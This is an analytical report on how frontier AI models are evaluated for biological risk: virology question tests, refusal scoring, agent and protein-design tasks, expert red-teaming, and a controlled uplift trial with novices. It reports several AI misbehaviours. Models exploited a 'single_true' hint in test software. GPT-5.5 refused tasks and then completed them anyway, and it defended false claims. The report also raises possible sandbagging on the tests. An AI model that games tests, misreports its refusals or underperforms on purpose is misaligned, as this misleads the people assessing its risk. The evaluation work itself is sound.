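| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

OpenAI's models gained about nine points between April and November 2026, so scores on this test are still climbing.

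The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a less advanced, open-source model that also roughly matched the human experts on the VCT's text-only questions, though it did no better than competing open-source models.

SecureBio attributes the models' lead to how it built the answer key. Each answer records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had assumed. Models are trained on papers, patents and online forums from the whole field, so they predict expert consensus well. If this explanation is right, a virologist who scores 22% may still be competent, and a model's high score partly measures how well it predicts expert opinion.

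### Other question tests

SecureBio has written two text-only tests modeled on the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with a few pathogens that experts considered especially open to misuse. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the pathogen test, higher than every human expert who took them.

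World-Class Biology is a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes a free-text answer, and SecureBio marks it against a list of points it must include and points it must not. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, writes that experts score under 15% because success often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to find. His note follows *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a farewell post by Donoughe, the outgoing head of SecureBio's AI group.

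Scores on this test also vary with a model's version and set-up. In SecureBio's April review, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. SecureBio's later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* said that the newer model scored 68%, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. To make comparisons fairer, SecureBio now runs the models through one standard process with identical settings and publishes all its scores on a public dashboard.

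OpenAI uses the VCT alongside three other tests of practical laboratory knowledge. One of these, ProtocolQA, comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation. Its writers took published laboratory protocols, inserted a serious error or removed a step, and described the failed result. The model must give a way to fix the procedure. The original test is multiple-choice, but OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to short-answer, which is harder because the model has no options to choose from. The report on Code World Model used 82 multiple-choice questions under the same name, so two "ProtocolQA" scores may come from quite different tests.

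Ho and Berg doubt that ProtocolQA reveals much about misuse. Its errors are artificial and may not resemble the mistakes people make in the lab, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

TroubleshootingBench partly addresses these objections. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out protocols they had used themselves, and to change several steps substantially if a protocol came from a publication. The scientists wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols about realistic mistakes and the failures that followed. Because the resulting protocols are not available online, neither a model nor an attacker can look up the correct version.

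The last of OpenAI's tests is a set of 60 questions on tacit knowledge that OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote together. They wanted questions that only people in the field could answer. Some require knowing the researchers involved or tracking them down. Others concern problems that people discover only when they try a procedure themselves.

The tests use different human comparisons, as the table shows.

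| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | Select all true statements | 36 virologists; mean 22.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Free answer marked against a list | Experts score under 15% |
| ProtocolQA (OpenAI's version) | 108 | Short answer | 19 scientists; 80th percentile 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Short answer | 12 scientists; 80th percentile 36.4% |
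| Gryphon Scientific set | 60 | Multiple choice, four options | Experts' most common answers; 80% |

For most of its tests, OpenAI compares the model with the 80th percentile of a group of experts. On the VCT, that standard is about 31%, higher than the mean of 22.1%. However, the groups are small. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad performance could shift it noticeably.

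For the Gryphon set, OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each question and scores those answers as if one person had given them. Pooling usually cancels out individual mistakes, so the pooled score should be higher than most of the experts' own scores. A model that scores below 80% might therefore still outscore the average expert.

### Three ways to count refusals

Models refuse some of these questions, and a reviewer has to decide how to count the refusals. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and refuses 20.

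| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 out of 100 | 60% |
| Exclude them | 60 out of 80 | 75% |
| Count them as successes | 80 out of 100 | 80% |

If refusals count as failures, the score measures how often a user of the tested version would get a correct answer. Excluding refusals gives an estimate of how often the model could answer correctly if it never refused, provided that the refused questions are no harder or easier than the rest. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on that rate, because it treats every refused question as one the model could have answered correctly.

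SecureBio excludes refusals from the scores it reports for its question tests. OpenAI publishes one score that counts refusals as failures and an adjusted score that counts them as successes. It uses the adjusted score to judge risk, on the principle that a safety test should not underestimate a model's abilities.

How refusals are scored can decide whether a model passes the 80% expert standard. On the Gryphon set, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% before adjustment and 90% after it. Those figures correspond to 38 right answers, six wrong ones, and 16 that the model refused or answered only in part for safety reasons. The model falls well below the standard if those 16 count as failures, but passes if they are counted as correct or excluded, which would give a score of about 86%.

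Both organisations' methods become unreliable when a model refuses many questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse questions at random, so those it answers may not represent the whole test. SecureBio marks such scores with a warning sign on its chart. OpenAI's method would instead give 100% to a model that refused every question.

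Changes in refusal training can also look like changes in ability. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to this rather than to new knowledge of biology. Testing a helpful-only version would largely avoid this problem, but SecureBio's published VCT score for GPT-6 Astra came from a version that could still refuse.

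Developers do not always publish enough information to compare results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on three models, all of which included some version of the VCT. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance, but left out the human baseline. The reports on Claude Opus 4 and o3 did not give labelled confidence intervals, so readers could not reliably rank the three models from the developers' figures.

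### Leaked questions and answer shortcuts

A model may score well because it has seen the questions before. This risk depends partly on how many people have copies. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the VCT, while Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's other three question tests as non-public. SecureBio builds hidden tasks and marker strings into its tests to check for leaks. ProtocolQA is more exposed because it starts from published protocols, and a model may have been trained on the correct versions.

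Even when a question is new to a model, the model may be able to answer it without using biology. For example, the true statements might be longer or more cautiously worded than the false ones. OpenAI found a similar shortcut in a different kind of test, in which a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told the model how many would bind, but some development versions inferred that only one would from a setting in the test's software whose name included "single_true".

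SecureBio describes VCT-v2, its revised version of the VCT, as "more shortcut-resistant". If models had relied heavily on shortcuts, their scores should have fallen on the new version, but GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on VCT-v2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. This is fairly good evidence that the models' lead over virologists is real. It would be stronger if the two versions were known to be equally difficult, since easier questions could offset the loss of shortcuts. The result is also evidence against leaked answers as the main explanation, but only to the extent that VCT-v2 contains new questions.

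### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio staff member Cai (2025) described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" a year ago. OpenAI is considering retiring the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench because of saturation, although GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench was only 63%.

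A test can stop being useful at scores well below 100% if some of its reference answers are wrong or open to dispute. Scores on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test may have reached that point. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.5% and GPT-6 Astra 65.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored only modestly higher than GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the models have stopped improving in this area or the questions they still get wrong have faulty reference answers.

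SecureBio noticed the second possibility when it first ran the VCT. In a few cases, models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, and SecureBio began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. A model that is more accurate than the people who wrote the key will lose marks for correct answers wherever the key is wrong. More expert review may not solve this because, according to Donoughe, scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on topics they consider uncontroversial.

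Donoughe's preferred solution is to have models predict the results of experiments and to score the predictions against the actual results. The questions can then be too hard for any expert to answer. But this method cannot judge new theories or choices of research direction, which Donoughe considers the most consequential part of science, because their value may take years to become clear.

### The gap between answering and doing

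A VCT question gives the model a clear description of the problem, the relevant details and a list of possible answers. A person in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter and then carry out the advice. Cai acknowledges that the VCT covers only a single exchange, whereas real troubleshooting usually takes several rounds of questions and attempts.

Critics add that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help. The VCT covers the problems beginners would meet at that point. This is plausible, but the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit on its core laboratory tasks from using models that already outscored virologists on the VCT.

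Physical skill may be part of the explanation. Ho and Berg distinguish knowledge that is hard to put into words from skill that comes only from hands-on practice, and no written exam can test that skill. They think sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, since much tacit knowledge is not physical and models have become good at that part. Even so, they would not infer real-world uplift from multiple-choice scores. Mueller and Donoughe, who ran the organisation's AI work when they wrote their review, say that how test performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question".

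After the VCT was complete, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model with that level of skill would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none of them was using a language model in their work. The survey was informal and dates from the test's early days, and many more scientists use AI now, but it shows that people may not immediately use an ability that a model already has.

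Ho and Berg conclude that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help anyone much, but a high score does not establish that a model would be useful in a laboratory. Even a low score is reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The leading models all score well above the experts, so the tests can no longer provide this reassurance about them. The tests remain useful for smaller and open models, where a reviewer may still need to check whether a model has reached the level of a specialist.

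## Agent tasks, design predictions and hands-on testing by experts

Besides answering questions, researchers have to find data, choose and run software, and try again when something fails. Reviewers therefore also have models complete whole tasks as agents and predict the results of real experiments, and they ask specialists to question the models at length.

### ABC-Bench and its human baseline

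*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from SecureBio and Active Site, describes a test of three computer tasks. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence by a standard method. In another, it writes a program for an inexpensive laboratory robot to do the joining. The third concerns how DNA-synthesis companies screen orders. Most models did less well on this task, which the paper attributes to the lack of a published method to follow.

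The agent receives written instructions, a command line and Python with a biology package. For the robot task, it can also search the web and test its program in the manufacturer's simulator. Another program then checks the agent's answer against fixed criteria. For the robot task, these include whether the code runs, moves the right volumes of liquid and incubates the mixture correctly. The agent earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, so an average score is not a success rate. A program with one wrong volume could score well and still ruin the experiment.

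For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of practice in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, earned $200 for each one they finished and were not allowed to use AI. To check that they followed this rule, the team took screenshots during the work and compared their answers with those of AI models. The biologists spent 175 hours in total. Every model outscored the median expert on every task it did not refuse. The table shows average scores out of 1, excluding refusals.

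| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of its attempts at the DNA task, so its perfect score covers only the rest.

The experts' average on the DNA task is misleading because their results varied so much. The published average, margin of error and percentile ranks are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring zero, four scoring about 0.75 and one getting full marks. If so, the best expert equalled the best model, and most of the gap between the averages comes from the experts who scored zero.

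Many of the experts may have failed at programming rather than biology. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally do the DNA task with a dedicated design tool or by hand, not by writing a script. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding. The experts also received no feedback between tasks, though feedback might have prompted them to spend more time checking their answers. A fairer comparison would let people use their usual tools. The current one shows that an agent can do these tasks in code better than many biologists can, but not that it is better at designing DNA.

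The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the models. Before marking the experts' scripts, the team corrected simple errors such as wrong indentation. When SecureBio ran ABC-Bench on GPT-5.5, it found strong biological reasoning but occasional errors of the same kind. If nobody corrected these, the model lost marks for mistakes that the experts were not penalised for.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high in June 2025. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, webcam photographs of the robot and the location of each ingredient. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program produced an error message, the assistant passed it back word for word, and the model usually fixed the fault at once. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts joined the DNA correctly.

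The model did better in the laboratory than it had in the simulator. The team attributes this to the agent not always checking its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors to the model until the program ran. A low score on an agent task can therefore reflect unchecked mistakes that an ordinary user could get the model to fix without knowing any biology. But three successes with a standard kit and a person on hand fall well short of showing that an agent can run its own experiments.

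### Designing proteins and rebuilding published models

ABC-Bench mostly involves ordinary programming. SecureBio built another test, ABLE, to find out whether language models can operate specialised biological AI models. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* describes this question as not yet systematically studied. The agent works through nine tasks from a dual-use protein-design project, starting with writing a plan for the whole project. Later tasks include finding a protein's structure in a public database, choosing design software, generating a new version of the protein and picking the best three of eight candidates.

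The agent can search the web and run code throughout. For some tasks, it can also use ProteinMPNN, an AI model that proposes sequences for a given protein shape, or study results from AlphaFold 3. SecureBio checks a database entry or a choice of software against a prepared answer, while another AI model marks the plan against a list of steps and details it should contain. Prediction software scores the new protein, so a high score means that other models rate the design highly, but nobody makes the protein to test whether it works. Human experts provided baselines for three of the nine tasks: writing the plan, generating the new protein and choosing the best candidates.

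On ABLE, GPT-5.5 sometimes did work that it had said it would not do. It refused the planning task in every run, but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. In another task, it sometimes declined and then completed some or all of the work. A reviewer who checked only for a statement of refusal would have overestimated the model's safety. SecureBio excludes all such runs from its adjusted scores, even those that earned marks, so readers need both the raw and adjusted scores to understand the results. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused the highest-level planning, but SecureBio reports that it did at least as well as any earlier model on every task it would attempt.

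ReproBAIT is a harder test of independent work. The agent receives a paper describing a biological AI model and must build a working version of that model on its own. The score is the rebuilt model's performance as a percentage of the performance reported in the paper, so the agent's work is compared with published research rather than with the work of a group of people under a time limit.

Developers sometimes restrict biological models that could be misused, but withholding a model gives less protection if an agent can rebuild it from its paper. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get round such safeguards by modifying or building harmful tools themselves.

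SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the originals' performance. It found that the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks, so at least one of its copies outperformed the published model. SecureBio's summary does not give an average for Astra, so the two results do not show how much the newer model improved.

Comparing average scores from different reports can be misleading. In September 2026, OpenAI published SecureBio's results on six tasks, where the helpful-only GPT-6 Astra averaged 83% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 69%. SecureBio's own earlier report gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 82%, most likely because it used a different set of tasks or a different set-up. Comparing 83% with 82% would suggest almost no improvement, but GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

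Even a perfect ReproBAIT score would leave open whether an agent can invent a new biological model, because the paper already explains what to build and shows that it works. In the same round of testing, the two versions of GPT-6 Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested that produced "designable" proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

### Predicting how a gene-therapy virus will behave

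Agent tasks measure whether a model can carry out work that somebody has already done. OpenAI tests biological design separately because its highest level of concern, Critical, includes helping an expert create a new kind of threat. In these tests, the model predicts the results of experiments, and OpenAI compares the predictions with the actual laboratory results.

The clearest example comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Gene therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus, to carry genes into a patient's cells. Researchers alter the virus's outer shell, or capsid, to make better therapies, but many alterations stop the capsid from packaging its genetic cargo properly. A model that could predict which versions will work would greatly reduce trial and error.

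OpenAI gives the model 5,000 capsid sequences, each with its measured packaging rate, and numerical descriptions of the sequences from ESM, a family of protein models. The model, which can write code and search the web, must predict the withheld packaging rates of 1,100 other sequences. The rates are on a logarithmic scale relative to AAV9, a standard form of the virus. A variant that packages as well as AAV9 has a value of 0, one that packages twice as well has 1, and one that packages half as well has −1.

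The score is the Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether the model put the variants in the right order. A score of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly the reverse order. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's predicted rank and its true rank. Suppose a model ranks four variants and swaps only the top two. Each of those is one place out, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The model can get every packaging rate wrong and still score 1, as long as the order is right. This suits the purpose, because a researcher mainly wants to know which variants to test first.

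A simple baseline method using ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. OpenAI consulted experts and set an indicative threshold of 0.600, which it calls preliminary. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, about three-quarters of the way from the baseline to the threshold. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so GPT-6 Astra did not improve on it here, though it did better on SecureBio's virology questions.

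The capsid test is only an indirect measure of dangerous ability. AAV is used in medicine, and the model learns from thousands of measurements of the same virus. Someone trying to design something new would rarely have so much relevant data. A model could therefore pass the threshold by analyzing data well and still be poor at original design.

### Unpublished data and the tests OpenAI retired

If an experiment's results are already public, a model can look them up or may have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore added three tests in September 2026 that use unpublished results from scientific collaborators.

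One of the new tests uses laboratory measurements of 411 slightly altered variants of SHP2, a human protein. The model receives about half the results and predicts the rest. Because SHP2 is well studied, OpenAI excluded well-known variants from the results the model must predict. The score is R², the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for.

Another test uses measurements of how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry a receptor from one of 35 mammals. The academics who did the experiment introduced no new mutations and used virus-like particles that could not reproduce. The last test covers 30 days of evolution in a virus that infects bacteria and in plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. At each stage the model receives the results so far and assigns a likelihood to every possible next mutation.

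The table gives the four design tests OpenAI now uses, with the better result from the versions of GPT-6 Astra it reported.

| Test | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Combined score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of virus and plasmids | Negative log-likelihood; lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

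GPT-6 Astra was furthest from the threshold on the evolution test, although the scale makes this hard to see. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over the mutations, as is usual, a gap of 3.18 means the model assigned about one twenty-fourth of the probability the threshold requires to the mutations that occurred.

Refusals do not seem to explain these results, so the models probably cannot yet do these tasks well. On SHP2, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than the other version, scoring 0.35 against 0.40. On coronavirus cell entry, it scored 0.45 against 0.42. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same four tests for its life-science model.

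Outsiders cannot rerun a test that uses unpublished data, and the data lose their value once a collaborator publishes them. OpenAI says it is working to refresh the datasets.

OpenAI retired two older design tests at the same time. One was the protein-binding test whose software revealed that only one of the five candidates was correct. The test was otherwise carefully designed, because AlphaFold 2 had rated all five highly, so the model could not simply pick the one with the best rating.

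GPT-6 Astra's score of 0% on the binding test is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and a model that picked one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. Both models may have named several proteins or none, in which case the scores partly reflect how they handled the instructions. A score of 0% is therefore weak evidence that a model does not understand protein binding.

In the other retired test, GPT-6 Astra designed DNA sequences to attract proteins that switch genes on and off. It competed with Ledidi, a free design program, on 550 tasks and won 11% of the time, below OpenAI's threshold of 90%. Another AI model, BPNet, scored the designs by predicting how strongly a protein would bind to the DNA. A winning design could therefore exploit an error in BPNet and fail in a laboratory. OpenAI expected this problem to grow as models became better at imitating BPNet's mistakes,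 and decided to focus on tests based on real experiments.

Laboratory tests of a model's own designs would be even stronger evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins the models designed. Designing a protein that binds is a different task from picking one out of five similar candidates, but the result makes it harder to take GPT-6 Astra's zero on the retired test as a sign that the model is bad at protein design.

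### Exploratory tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI tried several new kinds of test on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of three of them from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads the background and hypothesis for each experiment, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. A model that does this well could help researchers decide what to try first, a form of scientific judgement that troubleshooting questions do not cover. However, 21 results are too few for a precise score. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 right about one time in ten.

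In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop a new computational method for a problem such as predicting how stable a protein is or what an enzyme does. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately. Separate grades help because a model could score well on accuracy by copying a standard method, or on novelty with an idea that does not work. Novelty is harder to check than accuracy because it is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI tests creativity because it might lead to dangerous research of a kind that nobody has anticipated.

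Sequitur Research's test covers simulated laboratory work. The model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design experiments to check the results. It operated simulated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted data over what would have been several weeks of work, with no guidance once a run had started. This is much closer to a whole project than ABC-Bench's single robot program. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a novice working alone would not have, and it could include only the problems its designers thought of. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

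Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the established tests changed little, falling slightly on the question tests and improving slightly overall on the design tests. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, but this is a general concern about such models rather than a conclusion from the biology scores. The risk applies to design tests as well as question tests, because a model can easily make wrong predictions on purpose, even when scoring against real data makes it hard to be right by chance.

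### Hands-on testing by specialists

Liu and colleagues argue that a program should mark the answers in a good agent test, so that anyone who repeats the test gets the same result. Hands-on testing lacks this repeatability because a specialist questions the model freely, reading each answer and deciding what to ask next.

In SecureBio's review of GPT-5.5, the three scientists who tested the model hands-on had a combined 36 years of practical experience in virology and microbiology. Their specialisms ranged from viruses of the nervous system to the evolution of bacteria. They wanted to find out how willing the model was to answer high-risk questions and how far its dual-use knowledge extended. They spent a total of 22 hours testing two versions, or less than four hours per scientist on each version if they divided the time evenly.

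One of their exercises shows what a specialist can add. A tester described a set of samples and a research aim, and asked GPT-5.5 which experiments to do. The model's proposals largely matched a study that scientists had already carried out but not published. The tester then showed it two figures from that study, which it interpreted correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 had. A specialist can recognise a good plan even when it differs from the expected one. A fixed test could include a question like this only if somebody had thought of it beforehand and written a marking scheme that allowed for other good plans.

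GPT-5.5 also sometimes made claims that the papers it cited did not support. When the tester asked further questions, the model repeated and reinforced the false conclusion until the tester pointed out the error. A single question would not have revealed this pattern. An expert would probably catch the error, but a novice might not, so the model may be less useful to a beginner than its test scores suggest.

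GPT-5.5 often discussed sensitive subjects in general terms while withholding practical details. SecureBio's specialists judged that this probably limits how much such answers help a novice, but that they could still be useful to an experienced researcher who can fill in the rest. Under a marking scheme that rewards a model for leaving out details, the same answer would count as safe for everyone. In a later review of the helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's specialists concluded that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

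These conclusions are hard to reproduce. Each question depends on the previous answer, so two testers' conversations soon diverge, and a virologist will explore different subjects from a bacteriologist. The testers know which model they are using and may have expectations about it. GPT-5.5 was also hard to compare with GPT-5.4 because their safeguards differed. Publishing the conversations would let others check the specialists' judgements but would also release any hazardous answers.

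For these reasons, hands-on testing is better at finding problems than at measuring them. One clear example shows that a model can defend a false claim, but 22 hours of conversation cannot show how often it does. A reviewer can turn the specialists' findings into a fixed test and run it many times. A lack of findings is harder to interpret, since the specialists may not have asked the right questions.

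Turner reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra would reveal sensitive, non-public ideas about biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the group. They judged the model weak at this task and poor at combining known concepts into anything new.

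Their verdict is somewhat reassuring about what a novice could get from the model by asking simple questions. It is less informative about a skilled user, because the experts deliberately avoided using the knowledge that a skilled user would have. OpenAI has withheld the specific findings, saying they could draw attention to harmful ideas, so other specialists cannot judge whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

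## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

A model can outscore virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner, so researchers run controlled trials to measure uplift directly. They compare the results of people who do a task with AI and people who do the same task without it.

### How a trial works

Researchers first decide whom the participants should represent. They cannot recruit real attackers, so they use substitutes such as students or biologists with doctorates. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that researchers should describe the attacker they have in mind before the trial starts, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A result for undergraduates in a fully stocked laboratory may not apply to a state programme or to someone working alone in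 a garage.

The researchers then randomly assign people to groups. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated or skilled might all choose AI, and their success would make AI look more helpful than it is. The comparison group can usually use the internet but not AI. This is becoming harder to arrange because search engines and other software now include AI.

Novices cannot safely work with dangerous pathogens, so they do harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives criteria for these tasks. A task must stay safe when people make mistakes, and resemble something an attacker would need to do. Few people should be able to finish it without AI, because AI cannot do much to raise a success rate that is already close to 100%. The task should also have separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still try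 the next, and its results should be measurable with an instrument.

If 10% of the comparison group and 20% of the AI group finish a task, the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 2 as a ratio. Some studies report an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group, then divides the AI group's result by the comparison group's. In this example, it is (20/80) ÷ (10/90), or 2.25. An odds ratio always makes an effect look larger than the plain ratio does, and readers often confuse the two.

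Researchers also give a 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that AI makes no difference.

### Active Site's trial with 153 novices

The largest published trial in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

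An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The team blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Four people in that group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

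The trial had five tasks. Three formed a core series that represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The team kept the tasks biologically separate so that together they did not form a single working project.

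Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a procedure themselves, choosing materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the finished samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the scientists who assessed it did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table combines Hong and colleagues' ratios with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

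| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% interval: one to 11 days). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and the people who kept attending were no longer a random selection.

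Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

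Records of how participants used the models help explain the results. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for joining DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

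Using AI more did not seem to help. Heavy users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than light users, whereas people who did well on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed. A few able participants may also account for most of the completed sequences of tasks. Five people in the internet group succeeded at both joining DNA and producing the virus, when fewer than two would have been expected to if success at one were unrelated to success at the other.

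The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its analysis plan before learning which group each participant had been in. These precautions make it unlikely that industry funding influenced the main result.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

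The trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete the core sequence, and only weak evidence that it didn't. The interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a completion rate with AI anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

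The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the sequence. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting that increase would require about 440 people in each group.

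The trial was large enough to rule out the uplift its designers had expected, which was almost 22 percentage points. The upper end of the interval for the difference was about seven points. Most forecasters had also expected a substantial effect. Parry and colleagues report median predictions of 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' median predictions were 30% and 40%.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It assumes that AI has a similar but not identical effect on each task. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

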